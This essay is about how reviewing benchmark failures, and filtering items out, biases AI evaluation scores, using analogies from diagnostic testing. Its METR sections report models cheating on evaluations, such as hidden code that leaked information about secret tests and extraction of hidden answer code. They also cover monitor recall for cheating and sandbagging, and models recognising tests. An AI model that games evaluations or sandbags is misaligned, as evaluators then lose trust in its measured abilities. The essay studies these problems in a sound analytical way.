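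If culture gives no false alarms either, comparing the new test with culture alone puts its sensitivity at 360/400, or 90%, which is correct. Retesting adds the 90 extra infections to both numbers and gives 450/490, or 91.8%, which is slightly too high. Suppose instead that culture wrongly reports an infection in 1% of the 9,500 healthy people. Those 95 people count as infected, and the new test appears to have missed all of them. The comparison with culture then gives 360/495, or 72.7%, and retesting raises this to 450/585, or 76.9%, which is closer to the true 90% but still far too low.

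Hawkins and colleagues reached the same conclusion in general terms. Discrepant resolution always gives higher estimates than the original comparison, but either set may be more accurate. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually positive and that its size depends predictably on the tests' accuracy. These findings do not justify the practice in general, because a laboratory that knew the tests' accuracy well enough to predict the bias would have little need for the study.

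The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, discussed the question at a joint meeting of its advisory panels in February 1998 and issued draft guidance in 2003. The final version, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), is not legally binding, but it tells companies not to present a table of results revised by discrepant resolution or calculate performance from one. FDA knew of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect resolver. An unbiased estimate requires the best available method as the resolver, applied to the disagreements and to at least some of the specimens on which the two tests agreed.

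An appendix to the guidance describes a case with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and the established test agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. They disagree on the other nine, and a perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of these. Counting those eight as agreements raises the total to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

The example gives every patient's true status, which a real study would not have. The new test was right about 212 patients, or 96.4%. The established test wrongly contradicted it on eight patients, who correspond to spurious failures. The two tests agreed on the wrong result for seven others, who correspond to spurious passes. Six of those seven had the condition, which both tests missed.

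The original figure was therefore wrong by one patient and the revised figure by seven. In terms of the model above, there were eight spurious failures and seven spurious passes, far short of the two-to-one ratio at which the revision would have helped. The established test repeated seven of the new test's eight errors, so g was 7/8, or 87.5%. Even a very accurate test can have a high g if it tends to fail on the same specimens as the test used to check it.

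The revised table can also be used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, as FDA says nobody should:

| | Original comparison | After revision | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The revision makes the sensitivity estimate much less accurate because that estimate was already too high. It brings the specificity estimate closer to the truth, as Green, Black and Johnson would have expected. A company that reported only specificity could fairly say that discrepant resolution had helped.

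FDA adds that even resolving the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. This is because results can only move from disagreement to agreement. A coin would on average settle half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour, raising the agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. The effect on a benchmark can be far larger, because a model usually has more failures to review. In the 1,000-item example, a reviewer who excused failures by coin flip would add about 110 passes to the 780 and produce a score of 89%, compared with the careful reviewer's 82%. A large rise after a review is therefore not evidence that the review was thorough.

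FDA does not object to investigating disagreements, but it recommends listing the resolver's findings separately and leaving the original table unchanged. A perfect resolver can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a 2023 study of a test for infections in joint fluid, separately reported the results of further tests on discrepant specimens and did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

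The criticism has since become standard. The 2019 review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. In 2024, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gave discrepant testing as an example of how a study can introduce bias.

### When a higher score is the cautious one

An inflated score makes a model look better if the benchmark measures a useful ability, but worse if it measures a dangerous one. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm should worry most about underestimating it, and should therefore calculate an upper limit on its score.

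METR used failure-only review this way in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether the model, or others that OpenAI might build in the following six months, could greatly speed up AI research or survive on their own outside human control. Its main measure was the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

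METR then read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or that assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs, and kept the lower figure as its main result. The higher figure would have been an inflated score in a product announcement, but the bias didn't weaken METR's argument. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the risks it was assessing, and the higher estimate was still far below that.

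The upper limit accounts only for grading errors, not for a model that deliberately underperforms or that would do better with different tools. METR investigated both possibilities separately.

METR also reviewed passes. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR read the 27, judged that 14 were real cheating, and marked those as failures. This lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The lower figure is the cautious one for a claim about useful ability, but an evaluator estimating an upper limit on dangerous ability should also report the higher figure, since a model that cheats on a test might have been able to do the task honestly. METR reported both. With the most generous choices, counting the cheating as success and leaving out the seven faulty tasks, it got about 5 hours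 15 minutes.

These choices can matter much more with other models. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours with flagged cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts removed, and more than 270 hours with them counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

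The direction of the bias changes again in tests of how a model behaves. The result of these tests is usually the share of runs in which the model does something wrong, such as deceiving its user, so a low figure looks good. If reviewers read only the runs that a monitor flagged, they can clear false alarms but won't find misbehaviour that the monitor missed, so their review can lower the reported rate but not raise it.

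Suppose a model misbehaves in 60 runs out of 1,000. A monitor flags 50 runs, of which 30 are real misbehavior and 20 are false alarms, and it misses the other 30 cases. The flagged rate is 5.0%, a little below the true rate of 6.0%. After reviewers correctly clear the 20 false alarms, the rate falls to 3.0%, half the true rate.

How serious this is depends on how much the monitor misses. METR's monitor had caught 95% of the known cheating in a set of runs by other models. If it did as well on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it probably missed about one case besides the 14 that METR confirmed. The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was weaker. A monitor flagged seven runs and METR dismissed all seven after reading them, but in an earlier test the monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples. METR acknowledged that its sample was very limited. METR read every transcript in another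 set of 30 runs, which tested whether the model would resort to blackmail, leaking secrets or murder, so those results don't depend on a monitor.

Reviewers may also discard genuine misbehaviour because they think the scenario was unrealistic and the model probably knew it was a test. This objection can be reasonable, and METR itself expects that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tasks as tests. But a model that recognises a test may also behave well for that reason, so the objection applies equally to the runs in which nothing went wrong. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs of a scenario, discarding only those 10 leaves 90 runs with no misbehaviour. An evaluator who thinks the scenario is unrealistic should discard all 100.

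## Telling invalid items from hard ones

Removing items can make a score more accurate. If nobody could fairly pass an item, every model fails it regardless of ability, so it lowers the scores without giving any information about the models.

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 items are impossible. A model that passes 72 of the other 80 scores 72%, although it passed 90% of the possible items. A weaker model that passes 40 of the 80 scores 40% instead of 50%. The impossible items shrink the gap between the two models from 40 points to 32. They also cap every model's score at 80%, which researchers could mistake for a limit on the models' abilities. Removing the 20 items fixes both problems and raises the models' scores, but in this case the higher scores are more accurate.

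This argument holds only for items that really are impossible. If the 20 items were just very hard, both models would still fail all of them, and the results would look the same. The right score for the stronger model would then be 72%, and removing the items would hide what it can't yet do. A genuine pass proves that an item is possible, but failure by every model so far doesn't prove that it's impossible, because a later model may pass.

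Somebody therefore has to read the item to judge whether it is invalid or just hard. This judgment can be unreliable because harder items are often more ambiguous. They tend to have more parts, so their writers have more chances to leave something out. A reviewer who struggles with an item may also wrongly blame its wording.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known attempt to remove invalid items from a benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers who knew Python to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then examined each task separately. They were not necessarily experts in the software project the task came from, but they had time to get to know it.

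OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain two main questions, both answered on a scale from 0 to 3: whether the issue is clear enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution, and whether the tests would accept all reasonable solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three developers who reviewed it answered either question with a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. The instructions don't mention model results, so the developers had no obvious way to favour a model.

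OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, about 1,160, based on the developers' answers. The developers flagged 38.3% of all tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct repair, so at least 31% had both faults. About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new set with the best scaffold tested, up from 16% on the original benchmark. The filter kept 31.7% of the tasks, so if all the removed tasks had been impossible, the model should have scored only about 10.5% on the original benchmark (31.7% of 33.2%). To reach 16%, it must have passed roughly 8% of the removed tasks. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses or memorized fixes that had already been published, but the figure fits OpenAI's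 view that the filter was probably "overzealous".

The rule that one flag is enough to remove a task explains much of this. Suppose each of the three developers independently spots a real fault 60% of the time. All three then miss it only 6% of the time, so few faulty tasks remain. But if each developer also wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, the rule removes 27% of them. Harder tasks are more confusing, so if each developer wrongly flags 20% of the harder sound ones, the rule removes 49% of those. The remaining set then has a smaller share of faulty tasks than the original, but it is also easier.

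The developers did disagree a lot. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured the developers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.24 for the clarity of the issue and 0.41 for the tests, both well below the usual minimum of about 0.67.

Oliva and colleagues had tried the same procedure. Seven software-engineering researchers spent about 882 hours over seven weeks labelling 840 tasks from a similar dataset, with two people on each task. They met every week to discuss conflicts but never reached the minimum level of agreement. Their agreement about tests was higher in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth. It was lowest, at about zero, when they reached a project they didn't know well. Whether a task looks fair seems to depend on how well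 the reviewer knows the software, and unfamiliar software also makes a task harder.

The filter may still have done more good than harm. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are still flawed, although OpenAI's 2026 audit found more serious problems among the tasks that models failed.

### What the difficulty bands show

OpenAI anticipated the objection that it had simply made the benchmark easier. The developers had estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task, using four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. By their estimates, 22.2% of tasks in the original benchmark would take more than an hour, compared with 9% (45 of 500) in SWE-bench Verified.

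This shift can't explain much of GPT-4o's gain. Suppose GPT-4o never solved a task of more than an hour. Its 16% on the original benchmark would then mean that it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones. At the same rate it would score 18.7% on a set in which 91% of the tasks are short, far below 33.2%. (A further shift from the second band to the first could add something to this.)

OpenAI checked this more directly by comparing scores within each difficulty band. If a benchmark only gains a larger share of easy tasks, the overall score rises but the score within each band stays the same. This appears to have happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier subset. With SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. OpenAI concluded that the filter had removed impossible tasks from every band, as intended.

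The check rules out a simple change in the mix of bands, but hard tasks could still have been lost inside a band, because each band covers a wide range of task lengths. Suppose the band from 15 minutes to an hour has 100 valid tasks. Half need 20 minutes, and a model solves 40% of them. The other half need 50 minutes, and it solves 10%, so its score for the band is 25%. If reviewers wrongly remove ten of the quicker tasks and 40 of the slower ones, the model will solve about 17 of the remaining 50, or 34%, a rise of 9 points.

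The estimates also leave out the difficulty of working out what an ambiguous request means. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, the developers could estimate the time as if someone had already clarified it. A task whose main challenge is working out what the user wants, followed by a two-line repair, could therefore count as a 15-minute task. Reviewers are also likely to flag such tasks as vague, and removing them would raise the score in the easiest band, just as removing impossible ones would.

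OpenAI's figures suggest that the filter did remove harder tasks more often. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks would take more than an hour, and only 45 of these are in the final set. OpenAI kept as many of them as it could, so about 12% seem to have passed the filter, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. The published percentages fit two explanations. The longer tasks may really have had more faults, since tests for a large change have more details to get wrong. The developers may also have flagged longer tasks more readily.

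Even if every removal was correct, the removals changed the mix of shorter and longer tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of the shorter tasks and 40% of the longer ones. It would score 76.4% with the mix in SWE-bench Verified and 71.1% with the original mix. OpenAI published the difficulty labels, so anyone can reweight scores to match the original mix. Reweighting doesn't correct for the loss of harder tasks within a difficulty band.

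### Leaving out the intermediate cases

In medicine, studying too narrow a range of patients causes an error called spectrum bias. The FDA describes studies that include very healthy people and people with severe disease but omit intermediate patients, who are typically harder to diagnose. These studies overestimate how well a test performs in actual use.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect on COVID-19 antibody tests. They used 856 blood samples from a survey of residents of a German district. Their reference was how strongly each sample neutralized the virus in the laboratory, with a value of 20 or more counted as positive. They then recalculated each test's sensitivity without the 241 samples that had values between 1 and 100.

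| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, intermediate samples left out |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Without the intermediate samples, the figures were close to those the tests' manufacturers had published. Early manufacturers mostly had blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and such patients tend to have more antibodies.

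The 241 samples were valid, and Einhauser and colleagues chose them using a rule fixed in advance, without regard to the results of the four tests. Sensitivity rose anyway, because antibody tests are more likely to miss weak positives. Benchmark scores can rise in the same way when a fixed rule removes difficult items.

Medical statisticians distinguish two kinds of unclear result that benchmark builders tend to confuse. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, explain that an uninterpretable result, such as a scan too blurred to read, is invalid, while an intermediate result, which falls between clearly positive and clearly negative, is valid. Leaving out patients with intermediate results can make a test look more accurate than it is. Even a blurred scan needs some care, because the patient's illness may have caused the blur.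 If the blur is unrelated to the illness, the doctor can usually repeat the scan, much as a benchmark builder can repair a broken task.

According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is correct for that group. A cleaned benchmark can be defended the same way. GPT-4o's score of 33.2% may accurately measure how often it resolves clearly described issues with fair tests, but it overstates how often the model would resolve issues as programmers actually write them.

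### Clips that listeners disagree about

Researchers have measured a similar effect in speech emotion recognition, where a model identifies a speaker's emotion from a recording. There is no independent fact to put in the answer key, so dataset builders ask several people to listen to each clip and use the most common answer. Many then discard clips on which no emotion received more than half the votes. *Minority Views Matter* (Chou, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) reports that this majority rule removes 35.8% of the 7,442 actor-recorded clips in CREMA-D.

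A more lenient rule, the plurality rule, keeps any clip on which one emotion received more votes than each of the others, even if it received less than half. Chou and colleagues tested models under both rules. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that takes account of both missed emotions and false detections and gives each emotion equal weight. These are the results for CREMA-D when the models trained on a single label for each clip:

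| Clips used for training | Tested on majority clips | Tested on majority and plurality clips | Tested on the added clips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority clips only | 0.591 | 0.532 | 0.381 |
| All clips | 0.585 | 0.528 | 0.386 |

Leaving out the more disputed clips raises the score by about 0.06. A model trained on all the clips did no better overall (second row), so the lack of disputed clips in training does not explain why the first model did badly on them.

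The effect also appears beyond CREMA-D. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) averages the results of 18 experiments on four collections of recordings. Models trained on majority clips scored 0.408 on majority clips, 0.315 on majority and plurality clips together, and 0.231 on plurality clips alone.

These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from difficulty. If three of seven listeners hear anger, two hear disgust and two hear fear, the answer key is anger. A model that answers "disgust" is marked wrong, although two listeners gave the same answer. The added clips probably include some that are hard and some whose answer key is too narrow, and both kinds lower the score.

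A builder can sometimes change the answer key instead of dropping the clip. Chou and colleagues also scored models on every clip, using a key that can contain more than one emotion. If two of five listeners hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears nothing in particular, the key contains both anger and sadness. Scores from this key aren't comparable with the ones above because the marking differs. Riera, Ferrer and colleagues (2019), in *No Sample Left Behind*, had already argued for a more complete evaluation that includes clips without a majority label.

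The older practice continues in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which strongly recommends that researchers remove clips with an agreement score below 0.71. This threshold was chosen because it raises Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining clips to 0.667. But discarding the clips that people disagree about will raise agreement on the rest, so the higher alpha is weak evidence that the labels are better.

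Removing disputed clips can also change which emotions a benchmark covers. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that only a minority of the remarks in two conversation datasets had high agreement, and most of those were neutral. A benchmark limited to high-agreement remarks would largely test whether a model can recognize the absence of emotion.

Disagreement between annotators does not always mean that an item is difficult. *VoiceNet* (2026) compared 40 emotions and found essentially no correlation (0.02) between how often three experts were unanimous about an emotion and how well a model detected it. For example, the experts often agreed about interest and doubt, but the model detected both poorly. Because the study compared different emotions, disputed clips may still be harder within a single emotion. The result is still a good reason to measure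 the effect of excluding disputed items in each benchmark instead of assuming it.

### Disputed questions and unstated requirements

When experts disagree about the answer to a question, the reason matters more than the amount of disagreement. Suppose three of five physicists choose answer A and two choose B. If the two change their minds after seeing the others' calculation, the question is hard and should stay. If the two groups read the wording differently and both readings are reasonable, the question is invalid as written, and the builder should reword or remove it. If the field has not settled the matter, a key with one answer tests whether the model's answer matches the opinion of whoever wrote the key. Agreement is 60% in all three cases, so a rule that drops every item below some level of agreement can't tell them apart.

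Some disputes over whether a question is valid will remain unresolved. For medical tests that sometimes give an unclear result, the FDA advises against discarding those results and suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. A benchmark builder could treat disputed questions similarly and report a range, as with omitted tasks.

Unstated requirements are harder to judge, because filling in what a client forgot to mention is part of a programmer's skill. Suppose an issue asks for a button that saves a report, and a hidden test checks that the program doesn't silently overwrite an existing file. A skilled programmer might well think to prevent overwriting, but couldn't guess the exact wording of the deprecation warning in the scikit-learn task described earlier.

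OpenAI kept tasks that scored 1 for clarity, meaning the issue left some blanks but there was "a sensible interpretation" of what it required. It removed those that scored 2, meaning it was unclear what a successful solution would look like. OpenAI gives the scikit-learn task as an example of a 2 for clarity and a 3 for its tests.

Many tasks fall near the line between invalid and hard, and OpenAI's reviewers were in an awkward position to judge them because they had instructions to open the accepted repair before rating the issue. Seeing the repair can make a vague issue seem clear, but it can also draw attention to details the issue doesn't mention. A better but expensive check is to give the task to several skilled programmers who haven't seen the repair or the tests. If most of them meet the requirement without prompting, it is fair to expect a model to meet it too.

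### Irrelevant facts in word problems

A dispute about GSM-Symbolic shows how much can depend on how a reviewer separates invalid items from hard ones. Researchers at Apple published this variation on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in 2024. In one version, they added a sentence containing a number irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the researchers took such drops as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

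Apple did not release the questions with the added sentences. For a rerun in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Opus and GPT-5.5 then labelled each sentence as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. On the unfiltered questions, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 questions whose added sentence GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant, the three models tested lost between 0 and 2 points, which chance could explain.

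Some of the removed questions were clearly invalid. In one, according to the added sentence, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This could change the player's total, so a model that adjusts its answer is arguably right and the answer key wrong.

Other cases are less clear. The filter removed a question that mentions that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, but kept a question about a later total that mentions a worker's three unpaid days off in February. Both details are about the past, and a careful reader can ignore them. The test was meant to check whether models can ignore tempting but irrelevant facts, so a filter that removes the questions with the most tempting facts may remove valid hard questions along with faulty ones.

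The two auditors also disagreed about how strictly to judge the questions. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them and Opus kept 36%, and their agreement by Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, was only 0.32. The drop disappeared under either set of labels, so the finding doesn't depend on which auditor was stricter. The 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points, but enough to rule out a loss of 30 points.

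A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. If a model considers a sentence possibly relevant when labeling a question, it will probably use that sentence when answering. The labels may therefore predict which questions models fail, even though the auditors judged only the text. Opus was both an auditor and one of the models tested. GPT-5.5 was not tested, which helps, but it may misread the same sentences as other models. The rerun still gives good reason to doubt that the original drop measured reasoning alone. To find out how much of the drop came from invalid questions, researchers would need to give the removed questions to people and count how often they make the same "mistake".

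### A question to ask before removing an item

A useful test for any proposed removal is whether a reviewer who had not seen the result would have removed the item. Such a reviewer would clearly have removed the CORE-Bench task with the dead link. It is much less clear that they would have removed a wordy question that nobody had complained about until a favoured model got it wrong. If the reviewer would have accepted a pass on the same question without comment, the failure should count too.

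The FDA recommends that when experts have to construct a standard for judging a new medical test, they do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI similarly asked engineers to form an opinion from the issue, the tests and the reference repair before they looked at what models had done.

A reviewer who hasn't seen the results can still remove too many hard items, as the antibody study shows. The reviewer should therefore also be able to name the fault, such as a correct answer that the grader would reject or a missing fact that nobody could infer. The demand for an exact deprecation warning is such a fault, but a repair that would take an engineer four hours and a blood sample with few antibodies are just hard items.

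## What audits that start from failures have found

Reviewers who look only at one model's failures miss an error in the answer key whenever that model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If they review the failures of many models, they miss the error only when every model gives that answer. Reviewers have tried both approaches on real benchmarks, and a few have checked every item.

### Questions that at least one model missed

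For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, researchers at MIT gave several leading models questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key if only the key was wrong, and removed the question if its wording was at fault. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty. They call the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks, and meant them to be clean enough that a model could get a perfect score.

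They report these results for GSM8K and for SVAMP, another set of simple arithmetic word problems:

| | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the sample | 300 | 300 |
| Removed | 26 | 27 |
| Key corrected | 1 | 3 |
| Questions left | 274 | 273 |
| Errors per model before cleaning (average) | 10.1 | 18.8 |
| Errors per model after cleaning (average) | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Faults in the benchmark caused about half of the average model's errors on GSM8K and about three-quarters on SVAMP. (The paper's introduction says that 5% of GSM8K is faulty, but 27 of 300 is 9%.) Such faults caused none of the average model's errors on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles and 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's last few errors on an old benchmark are mostly caused by faults in the benchmark.

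The reviewers knew that at least one model had missed each question they reviewed, which may have made them more inclined to find fault with the question. But they also judged many of the misses to be real mistakes by the models, and they checked by hand every error that remains in their results.

The researchers removed 26 faulty questions from GSM8K, but the average model's error count fell by only about five, so the average model must have matched the answer key on roughly 21 of the 26. Average accuracy still rose, from 96.6% to 98.1%, because the models did worse on the removed questions than on the rest.

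If a typical model agrees with the key on four out of five faulty questions, there are probably other faulty questions on which every model agreed with the key. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their count of faults as a lower bound. Their example is an ambiguous question that all the models read the same way as the person who wrote the key. Overlooking such a question does little harm to a score, since the models understood what the writer meant. It is worse to overlook a wrong key that all the models repeat, because every model is then marked correct for a wrong answer.

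The paper offers limited evidence about how many faults the method misses. Fourteen experts had separately re-annotated part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 100 of their high-school mathematics questions were also in the MIT sample. The two reviews agreed on 99 of these questions, and in the remaining case an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This agreement is reassuring, but the MIT researchers removed only two of their 270 high-school mathematics questions, so there were few faults for either review to miss.

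The second hint comes from VQA v2.0, a set of questions about photographs. It was the only benchmark in which the researchers checked every question, because its original answers were in a different format. They removed 352 of its 600 questions (59%), compared with at most 34% from any other benchmark. The fuller check may explain only part of the difference, because questions about photographs are often ambiguous (one asks whether a baby is wearing socks when the picture doesn't show).

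EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. They flagged 69 questions as disputed, and 63 of those (91%) had wrong answer keys. By comparison, when Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag doubtful labels in 2021, human workers confirmed errors in only about half of them.

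Stronger models are evidently better at pointing reviewers to wrong keys. But the 63 wrong keys found are only 1.2% of the questions, and the hit rate doesn't show how many others remain. A question would not have looked disputed if all 12 models had given the key's wrong answer.

### Failed and successful runs in METR's tests

METR has looked for errors among both failures and passes, so its results can be used to compare the two. METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate on 170 software tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it, which METR estimates mostly by timing contractors. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Few of the tasks are very long, so a handful of spurious failures on long tasks can change the estimate considerably.

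When METR excluded seven problematic tasks it had found among failed runs, its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR expected that removing other faulty tasks would raise the estimate a little more. The 46-minute rise was small compared with the margin of error, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Leaving out the same seven tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 56 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was therefore about 18% longer than GPT-5's with or without the tasks. A biased procedure can leave the comparison between two models unchanged if the evaluator removes the same items for both models and the models do about equally badly on them.

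The seven tasks mattered more at a higher level of ability. METR also calculated a time horizon for an imaginary agent that matches the best result any real agent achieved on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic ones, an increase of more than half. METR warns that both figures are biased upward, because they use the luckiest agent's result on every task and may include runs in which an agent cheated. They still roughly indicate the longest time horizon the tasks can measure, and faulty tasks lower that limit a great deal.

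METR's check of successful runs had a larger effect than its check of failures. It marked 14 runs as failures for cheating, about 4% of the runs it screened, and this reduced the estimate by about an hour. Dropping the seven tasks raised the estimate by 46 minutes. An evaluator who had corrected only the failures would have reported about 5 hours 15 minutes instead of 3 hours 28 minutes.

However, METR's monitor searched only for cheating, so it would not reveal spurious passes in which a task's scoring accepted an honest but incomplete solution.

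Cheating was a much bigger problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

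The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

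Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, if the model cheated in ways that METR didn't detect, or too low, if the model could have done some of the tasks without cheating. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, started from one model's failures. OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 of 500 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the engineers saw o3's attempts.

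The second check was important because six reviewers are even more likely than three to include one who wrongly flags a sound task.

OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults that made them "extremely difficult or impossible". In 49 of these, the tests required details of the repair that the task didn't specify, such as the function name in the pylint example. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one repair to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs. The task described only one of them, but its tests covered all three, and models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

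All 82 tasks had passed the screening by three developers that OpenAI used to build SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that the screening missed many faults, even though it removed most of the tasks it examined. The engineers in 2026 may also have been stricter than the developers.

If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. The true share could be higher, because the audit excluded the other 362 tasks. Those are the tasks that o3 solved consistently, so they are the most likely to have tests that accept incomplete repairs. OpenAI's published categories for this audit don't include such tests.

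OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the 82 tasks are impossible or just very hard, but at least one model has since passed most of them. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score in February, 80.9%, was consistent with that limit. On Vals AI's September 2026 leaderboard, 16 models scored above it in the same simple scaffold. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 97.0%, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

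One explanation is that models have memorised the repairs, which are public. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it apparently remembered how Django had changed.

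To look for more evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, human repair and tests, and tried to get the other model to reveal details of them. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. The three models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced the human repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

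This is strong evidence that models have seen some of the repairs. It is weaker evidence about the 82 faulty tasks, because OpenAI does not report how many of them the models could recall, and its published examples may include tasks with no serious fault.

The other explanation is that the engineers were too strict. A detail missing from the description may still follow from the conventions of the surrounding code, and a thorough programmer fixing the SymPy function might notice the other two bugs. OpenAI itself says that some models might think to create a function called `get_annotation` in the pylint task.

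Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks altogether, so it passed at least 34 of the 49 whose tests require unstated details. It is unlikely to have guessed 34 arbitrary details correctly, so it probably remembered many of them or was able to work them out.

Both explanations also fit the improvement since February. Newer models may have been trained on more copies of the repairs, including public discussions of the faulty tasks, and they are better at programming. Memorisation probably explains a good share of GPT-5.2's 31 passes, given what its reasoning contained in the `edit_only` case. I am less confident about the 67, because neither the leaderboard nor OpenAI's audit tests how the later models found their answers.

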